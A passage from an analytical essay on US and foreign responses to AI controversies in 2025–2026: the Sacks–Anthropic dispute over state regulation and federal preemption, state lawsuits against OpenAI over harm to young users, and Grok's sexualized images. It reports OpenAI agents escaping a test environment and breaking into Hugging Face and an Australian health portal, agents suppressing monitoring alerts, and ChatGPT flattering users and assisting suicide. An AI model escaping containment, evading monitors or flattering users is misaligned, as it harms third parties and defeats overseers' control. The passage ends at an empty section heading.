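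Near the end of the essay, Clark wanted the labs to tell the public about their fears and to listen to the public's. He wrote that people worried about jobs, mental health or misaligned systems should force the companies to publish data. He predicted that AI would no longer be discussed only among elites, and that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He wanted transparency rules in place before such a crisis. The essay did not mention California or any particular bill.

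Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects.

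Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", and Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman. When Bloomberg suggested that Sacks's criticism had led to federal scrutiny of Anthropic, Sacks denied it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use, and said the company had chosen to present itself as Trump's foe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

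Amodei answered on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He began with points of agreement with the Trump administration, citing a $200 million contract with the Department of War, Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and a remark by Vice President JD Vance about maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its harms. He said Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because it blocked state action and offered no federal rules in return. He said the company would prefer a single national standard, and had proposed one, but had backed SB 53 because Congress was slow. He also said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. He thought selling advanced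 chips to China was a greater danger to America's lead than any state law.

The exchange itself led to no official action against Anthropic. In early December, Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties to try to repair relations (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

### Was it regulatory capture?

Sacks's argument is stronger than its wording on X suggests, and it holds even if Anthropic is sincere. A regulation has a fixed cost, because someone must read it and document compliance whether the company has ten employees or ten thousand. If each state defines "developer" or "high risk" differently, a startup with national customers pays that cost many times over. It can't easily offer a different model in each state, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for the whole country, though most Americans can't vote there.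 A large lab can afford to comply and may welcome the rules, since they keep out newcomers. Frightening predictions, even sincere ones, make legislators more willing to pass such rules. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal sellers and the churches that both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Sacks also said that only China could beat the United States in AI, and that slowing American companies would help it.

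The size of the burden is harder to establish. S&P Global (2025) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, but this does not measure what state laws cost a startup.

Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for the states' activity. The Stanford count begins five years before the company was founded. Anthropic had little to do with the many laws on deepfakes or consumer protection, and Republican governors defended them without its help.

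Anthropic's requests are some evidence against the charge of capture. It lobbied against the moratorium and for SB 53, and it wanted national transparency rules and strict export controls on chips. It also proposed exempting small companies, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to burden small rivals. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because SB 53 puts some lighter duties on any developer whose training run passes a computing threshold, whatever its revenue. But only a very well-funded startup would reach that threshold. If the law mainly protected established labs, Anthropic's established competitors should have welcomed it, but none publicly did. Microsoft and Meta wanted the moratorium, so they too were seeking the regulation that suited them.

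There is better evidence for a narrower version of the charge, that Anthropic's support for regulation also serves its business. SB 53 largely required what Anthropic already did, so the company had to change less than a lab that published little. Export controls on chips weaken its Chinese competitors, and a reputation for caution helps it win customers and recruits. Some safety advocates make the opposite criticism, because Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047 in 2024 before giving that bill qualified support. All of this is consistent with a company that wants regulation and prefers rules it can easily follow, but it is weak evidence of a plan to crush startups.

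The argument that state laws create a patchwork of rules has gained some force since 2025. By June 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed a bill that borrowed from California's law and added a requirement to hire an independent auditor, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Labs may therefore face similar but not identical requirements in several states, although few startups will.

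### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to block state AI laws, using the annual defense bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to that bill because it passes every year. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on November 19 that Republicans were circulating new language, a day after Trump publicly endorsed the idea. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it a giveaway to Big Tech. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, objected that such additions need agreement between the parties' leaders on the relevant committees, and that this one had none.

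Opponents also cited recent news. In a letter published by Representative Matsui's office (2025), House members mentioned the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which they said a chatbot had encouraged. Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

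Publicity explains this defeat less well than the one in July. Rogers's objection would apply to any unrelated measure without bipartisan support. The earlier vote and the stories about chatbots probably made that support harder to find, but he did not cite them as reasons.

The White House had already drafted an executive order against state AI laws. The draft leaked in the same week that Trump endorsed the defense-bill measure, and officials put it on hold while Congress decided. Trump signed the order on December 11, nine days after Scalise's remark. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he repeated Sacks's argument about how a patchwork of 50 regimes affects startups. He also complained that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

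The order gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had 30 days to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and had to make the states on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.
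- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- Two White House advisers, Sacks among them, had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and government purchasing from the proposed statute, but it does not stop the task force from challenging them. However, the White House said it would not go after laws that protect children.

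None of this cancels a state law, since preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. The task force therefore has to persuade judges, and it will be difficult to win with one of the order's main legal theories, that a state may not burden commerce in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument and let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allows. Trump wrote in the order that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard.

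Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized major outlets for headlines wrongly announcing that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. Such headlines could have helped the order achieve its aim if state legislators had believed them and stopped pursuing AI laws.

Most states did not back down after the executive order, which threatened them with lawsuits and the loss of federal grants. About a week later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to write safety protocols and report serious incidents. She had first negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, which the industry preferred to the original text. The act's sponsor, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress, and super PACs that favor preemption spent money on the race. There is little evidence that publicity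 got the law signed, but the order's threats evidently did not stop Hochul. ABC News reported that by June 2026 state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

In May 2026, before any court had ruled on its 2024 law, Colorado replaced it with a milder one based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) says that both xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law. In June, however, ABC News found no sign that the administration had carried out its threat to take a state to court. Both accounts may be correct if the department joined xAI's case instead of starting its own. Colorado's legislators had already delayed the old law in August 2025, before the order existed, so the litigation was at most one reason for the change.

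The moratorium failed because of a few senators who had to answer to voters. Trump could sign the order alone and cannot run for president again, so he had little reason to let the polls stop him. But he could only direct federal agencies, and a year later most state AI laws were still in force.

### Preemption in 2026

The administration therefore still needed a statute. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it offered little protection. In July, nearly four months after the order's deadline, the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement in which it argued that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

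In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a bill that would require large frontier developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and, in return, bar states from regulating AI development for three years. The bill addressed the complaint that the 2025 moratorium gave the public nothing in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and important members of both parties also criticized it.

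In September, when the industry's warnings about its own models filled the news, members of Congress called for guardrails but could not agree on any. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Neither party had united behind a plan, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). It seems that the warnings made it harder to win support for preemption but didn't produce the votes for anything else, although a focusing event is supposed to break this kind of deadlock.

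Public opinion has been more effective at stopping bills than at passing them, partly because of how Congress works. Polls favor both opponents of preemption and people who want national safety rules. The opponents of preemption win whenever Congress does nothing, because state laws then stay in force, but passing national rules requires majorities in both chambers and the president's signature.

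The proposals have also become less ambitious. The current version of the Obernolte-Trahan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois measures. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline more favorable to the states. It calls for "floor preemption", under which states could demand more of developers than federal law does, but not less, as with the federal minimum wage.

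Broadband Breakfast notes that someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. With a federal floor, the White House would also lose most of what it wanted, since a company could still face fifty sets of rules, each at least as strict as the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

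## Reports of chatbots harming young people, and the lawsuits by US states

While Congress argued about new AI laws, state attorneys general began to use existing laws. By mid-November 2026 at least twelve states had sued OpenAI under general consumer protection and public nuisance laws. Most of these suits concern people, many of them young, who harmed themselves or others after conversations with ChatGPT. Families had been suing chatbot companies since 2024, but officials began to respond quickly only in August 2025, within weeks and once within a day.

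### From a news story to a state law

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules, which the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed bots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The next day Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, announced an investigation and demanded every draft of the rules. The story almost certainly prompted the investigation, since his letter to Meta quoted examples that Reuters had reported. But Hawley had long criticized Meta and had held a hearing about the company in April, so another chairman might not have acted on the same story.

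On August 26, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his suicide, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but no one had intervened. OpenAI later denied causing his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

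Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, were already in talks with OpenAI. Both had a say over the company's plan to restructure because a nonprofit controlled it. The Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025) reports that they met OpenAI's lawyers and then, on September 5, sent a letter expressing "serious concerns" about children and teenagers. Bonta said he was "absolutely horrified" by news of harm to children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.

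On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and the chatbot maker Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots and limit harm to minors. Such orders require companies to provide information for a study and do not accuse them of breaking the law. Five days later Matthew Raine testified before Hawley's subcommittee, as did Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died.

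California's law on companion chatbots has an even longer history. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, months before Adam Raine's death and the Reuters report. Garcia campaigned for it, and Governor Newsom signed it on October 13. The law requires companies to maintain a procedure for handling talk of suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and keep sexually explicit material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue. The August stories did not prompt the bill, but they probably made it harder to veto.

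On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the bots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it might amount to a complete ban on teenagers using them. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had backed the stricter bill and withdrawn its support from Padilla's after legislators weakened it. Public anger helped get a law passed, but the industry still had considerable influence over which bill became law.

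### What the companies changed first

The companies responded faster than lawmakers did. Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its bots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or romance with teenagers. OpenAI announced parental controls on September 2, a week after the Raines sued, and released them by the end of the month. Parents could link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. On the morning of the Senate hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and treat them as minors when it was unsure. In November, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots.

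No court had ordered any of this. Bonta told Bloomberg in late September that he was "encouraged" by his conversation with Altman and thought OpenAI was working urgently, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bad publicity, the threat of damages and the need for Bonta's cooperation on its restructuring would all have pushed OpenAI in this direction. It isn't possible to say how much each contributed, but OpenAI might have moved more slowly if it had needed nothing from California. At the end of October, Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety.

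OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections, in August 2026. In October, Common Sense Media said that some of these protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults for now, according to an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Oregon's lawyers later alleged that the teen version failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

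### Why these cases move officials

Evidence is mixed on whether people care more about a named child than about statistics. In a well-known experiment, *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people five dollars and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. A larger replication in 2023 found no such effect.

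Officials also have more practical reasons to respond. Grieving parents are difficult witnesses to oppose in public, and companies rarely try. The parents' lawsuits produce evidence, such as chat logs with the chatbot's exact words, which prosecutors can quote. Republicans and Democrats also disagree less over harm to children than over most AI issues. In October 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

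Attorneys general have the most freedom to act. Voters elect them in 43 states, and they can sue under existing laws without new legislation. They had also been coordinating for some time. Law360 counted 44 who signed a letter in August 2025 urging technology companies to protect children from chatbots and social media, and 42 who demanded in December that 13 companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings. "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait," said Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a letter that 36 attorneys general sent to Congress between August and December, opposing preemption and citing risks to children in particular.

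Private lawyers are part of the explanation too. The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Some plaintiffs' firms also work directly for states. Kentucky, which sued Character.AI in January 2026, hired a firm that had helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media addiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Such firms usually take a share of what the state recovers, so they have a financial reason to bring promising cases to attorneys general regardless of media coverage.

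### The states sue OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. Less than two weeks later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the states wanted records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and "sycophancy", the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Most of the suits came in the autumn.

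| Filed in 2026 | State | Attorney general's party | Main claims | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | Republican | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Penalties, damages, surrender of profits, changes to ChatGPT |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Republican, except in Arizona | Deceptive claims of safety; misuse of children's data | Penalties, damages, stronger protections; in some suits, limits on self-improving models |
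| October 23 | Texas | Republican | Deceptive practices; failure to verify users' identities | Penalties, no access for minors, outside approval of new models |
| November 16 | California | Democratic | Public nuisance; misleading the public about safety | Changes to business practices, surrender of profits |
| November 17 | Oregon | Democratic | Deceptive and unconscionable practices | At least $2.035 billion, stronger safeguards |

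The central claim in most of these suits is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. This is easier to prove than the Raines' claim that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death, because a state seeking penalties for deception generally has to show only that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers. Suing over OpenAI's own promises also helps the states avoid a common defense of internet companies, which is that federal law protects them from liability for what their users post.

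Florida added several other legal theories, including strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be responsible for injuries even if it was careful. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims in a complaint of more than 80 pages, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, citing "his utter disregard for the risk to human life" (complaint published by the Florida Attorney General's Office).

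The complaint draws on both national publicity and local evidence. Florida's lawyers used the death of Adam Raine, who lived in California, to illustrate "the danger to minors", according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida prosecutors had also read the ChatGPT logs of Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says those logs led to a separate criminal investigation, which was still open when the state sued. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the investigation later expanded to a killing at the University of South Florida, and that OpenAI denies responsibility, saying ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public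 sources. The Florida State shooting would probably have led prosecutors to OpenAI even without the publicity about Raine's death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the eight complaints that states filed against OpenAI on October 14. Each state filed in its own courts, but the states coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI designed it to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people would depend on it, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Many of these allegations repeat what states had said about Meta's social networks. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state.

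That settlement is a strong rival explanation for the October suits, because it showed that the same arguments could lead to a large payout. It can't explain Florida's suit or the 42-state subpoena, because both came before it.

Electoral advantage is another possible motive. Six of the eight states were due to elect an attorney general on November 3, less than three weeks after the filings. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton was in a close race for the US Senate, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, was financing his campaign. But Paxton already had a record of such cases, and Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, lists Roblox, TikTok and Meta among the companies he had sued or settled with in the previous year. California and Oregon waited until two weeks after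 the election, too late for a lawsuit to win votes that year. The election may have affected when some states sued, but it doesn't explain all the lawsuits.

Oregon offers the best evidence that cases in the news can lead to a lawsuit far from where they happened. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Dan Rayfield, the state's attorney general, said he was suing because of incidents across the country, not a specific incident in Oregon. This admission is more believable than most official explanations because a prosecutor would normally prefer to point to a local victim. Rayfield also presented the suit as part of a new "Keeping Kids Safe" initiative, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), so he was seeking publicity as well as responding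 to it.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that ChatGPT had "industry-leading" protections for younger users that many competing products lacked, while acknowledging that no system is perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". AsiaOne notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may date from before ChatGPT for Teens. If so, a judge could be less willing to order further changes, though the timing would not excuse earlier deception. All the state suits were still at an early stage in December 2026.

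### California and the attack on Hugging Face

California's suit, by contrast, arose from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fifteen states then wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices, as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

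His main legal theory is public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as clean water or safe streets. A state can bring such a claim without waiting for a large number of victims, and a judge can order the defendant to stop. It is much less certain that the theory covers the development of a technology. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017, an appeals court there upheld a ruling that paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes.

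Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety practices. He wants a court to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

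Bonta used some of OpenAI's disclosures against it. He cited its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its November research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. The eight states had likewise quoted OpenAI's statements about Hugging Face. Prosecutors can hardly ignore a company's admissions, but a lab watching this case could conclude that publishing less is safer. Laws such as SB 53 limit that temptation by requiring some disclosures.

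Bonta responded less harshly to the more emotional story. In 2025, after the death of a California teenager and heavy national coverage, he negotiated with OpenAI and praised its cooperation. In 2026, after an attack on another company, he sued. By then he had lost some of his bargaining power by approving the restructuring, and he had another year's experience of OpenAI's promises, which may explain the difference.

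### How common is the harm?

Some critics object that vivid cases lead to bad policy. They argue that a few terrible deaths can persuade legislators that a product is dangerous even when it helps far more people than it hurts, and that the resulting rules may take it away from the people it helps. Known deaths are few compared with the number of users. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, while the private suits against OpenAI number in the dozens, and some of those involve adults or injuries other than death.

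Lawsuits are a poor measure, though, since families can sue only if they find the conversations. The most useful figure comes from OpenAI itself. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that meant

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

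This figure includes many people who would have been suicidal anyway, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT puts in danger. In 2023, about one in five American high school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. But even a small failure rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1 percent of these users, that would be 12,000 people a week.

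Chatbots may also prevent some harm. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025). They found that 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and that 93 percent of those had found the advice helpful. But people can find bad advice helpful, especially from a system that tends to agree with them. To learn whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide, researchers would need to follow similar young people with and without access to chatbots. Without such studies, nobody can reliably estimate how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent.

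OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. The lawsuits involve the few who talk to it for hours, and an average gives little information about them. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

The objection that such harm is rare is weak against modest measures. Regulators often require repairs for rare defects. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014 over an ignition switch that it linked at the time to 13 deaths. An alert to parents or a better response to talk of suicide costs little and may save lives even if the danger is rare. The case for barring all minors from ChatGPT, as Texas wants, is much weaker, because a ban would also take the chatbot away from the large majority who use it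 for schoolwork.

Some of the states' other demands have little to do with children. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the eight want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, a power that no federal agency has. Iowa brought a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse". These measures would need their own justification, because the deaths of teenagers are not evidence for or against any of them.

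## Grok's sexual images and the Medicare breach: responses outside the United States

American states had to apply consumer protection laws written long before chatbots existed. Some other governments have regulators with direct power over online services, and two scandals in 2026 gave them reasons to use it. In January, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualized images of real people and posting them in public. In September, Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal three months earlier.

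### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025, xAI's social network X made it easy for users to edit any posted picture with Grok. People replied to photographs of women with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results underneath. Some of the images appeared to show children. By early January, news organizations around the world were reporting on it.

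AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined about 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. It found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and that 2 percent showed people who looked 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized and that about 23,000 of those appeared to depict children. The New York Times estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

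The estimate for children rests on few images. It amounts to 0.5 percent of the total, so the sample must have contained about

0.005 × 20,000 = 100 such images.

Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the researchers had to judge age by appearance. A bigger problem is that CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total of 3 million includes images of invented people and of people who had asked for the picture themselves. Nobody knows how many real people Grok undressed without their consent. CCDH is also a longtime opponent of X, which sued it in 2023 and lost. But the newspaper's count suggests that CCDH had the scale about right.

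X limited image requests to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14 it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after that, it still produced sexualized images for 45 of their first 55 requests, including some where they had said the person did not consent.

### Blocks, investigations and new offenses

| Place | January 2026 | What followed |
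|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on January 10, the first country to do so | Restored access on February 1, under supervision, after X made written commitments |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on January 11, after two notices to X and xAI | Restored access on January 23, after X added safeguards |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12 | Creating such images without consent became a crime in February; the data protection regulator opened a second investigation |
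| European Union | The European Commission told X on January 8 to keep its documents on Grok, and opened a formal investigation on January 26 | In May, negotiators agreed to ban AI "nudifier" systems |
| United States, federal | The Senate passed a bill on January 13 to let victims sue the people responsible | In May, a 2025 law began to require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint |
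| California | The attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 and demanded two days later that xAI stop | 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on January 23 |

Publicity clearly came before all these steps, but officials hardly needed journalists to learn about the images, since Grok posted them publicly and politicians were among the people depicted. The coverage probably had more effect on how quickly officials responded. Malaysia's regulator gave X about a week to satisfy it, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation about a week after its first urgent inquiry.

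### The Pentagon adopts Grok

On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks later that month, alongside Google's Gemini. He spoke at a Texas site owned by SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies. Hegseth promised that the department's AI "will not be woke" and said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The second remark seemed aimed at Anthropic, which was then arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

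The Pentagon had already decided to use Grok before the scandal. In July 2025 it gave xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and on December 22 it said it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, early in the new year. The images could still have delayed or stopped that plan, but they did neither. The July contract had also gone ahead despite bad publicity. It came six days after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, for which xAI apologized.

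Hegseth's complaint about "woke" AI repeated the July 2025 order on ideological bias in government models. It suited Grok, which Musk had promoted as an alternative to politically correct chatbots. But it is a weak explanation of what the Pentagon bought, because Gemini was on GenAI.mil before Grok and the Pentagon added ChatGPT in February. It looks more like a reason Hegseth gave an audience for a policy of buying from nearly everyone.

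### Why one scandal led to such different treatment

Legal powers explain much of the difference in speed. Indonesia and Malaysia can order internet providers to block a service without going to court, and Indonesia has long blocked pornography this way. Ofcom has to investigate before it can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and it normally needs a judge's order to block a site. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6 percent, but its cases take years. It opened its first investigation of X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. The United States has no equivalent regulator, and in January its new rule on removing intimate images would not take effect for another four months.

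The scandal also exposed gaps in regulators' powers. Ofcom said that Britain's Online Safety Act did not let it investigate images people made in the separate Grok app, because the act does not cover every kind of chatbot. In February the British government promised to extend the act.

Musk's connection to Trump is the more suspicious explanation. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then worked in the White House. A former Pentagon AI official told NBC News that the July contract "came out of nowhere", since the department had not been discussing xAI when he left that March. But Musk and Trump were quarreling bitterly in public when the Pentagon signed it, and three of xAI's rivals got the same terms. Musk's connection may have helped xAI win the contract, but it is hard to show that it shielded the company in January.

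The administration defended X abroad. A State Department official said "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned the network, and in December the department had imposed visa bans on five critics of American platforms, including the head of CCDH. But the administration objects to most foreign regulation of American technology companies, whoever owns them. For example, it has attacked Australian rules that mainly affect Meta and Google. It also did not defend the images themselves. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said Vice President Vance agreed with him that the images were unacceptable.

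The Pentagon and Ofcom most likely responded differently because they have different jobs. The Pentagon buys software for soldiers and office staff, and its work does not concern the abuse of women on a social network. California's attorney general, whose work does, acted within two weeks, and the 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI came from both parties. Comparing the Pentagon with Ofcom therefore exaggerates the difference between the two countries. It is fairer to compare Ofcom with the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. Neither announced an investigation of xAI that month, although the Justice Department said it would prosecute people who made or possessed AI images of child abuse. Weaker legal powers and political reluctance could both explain the inaction, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

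### The Medicare breach

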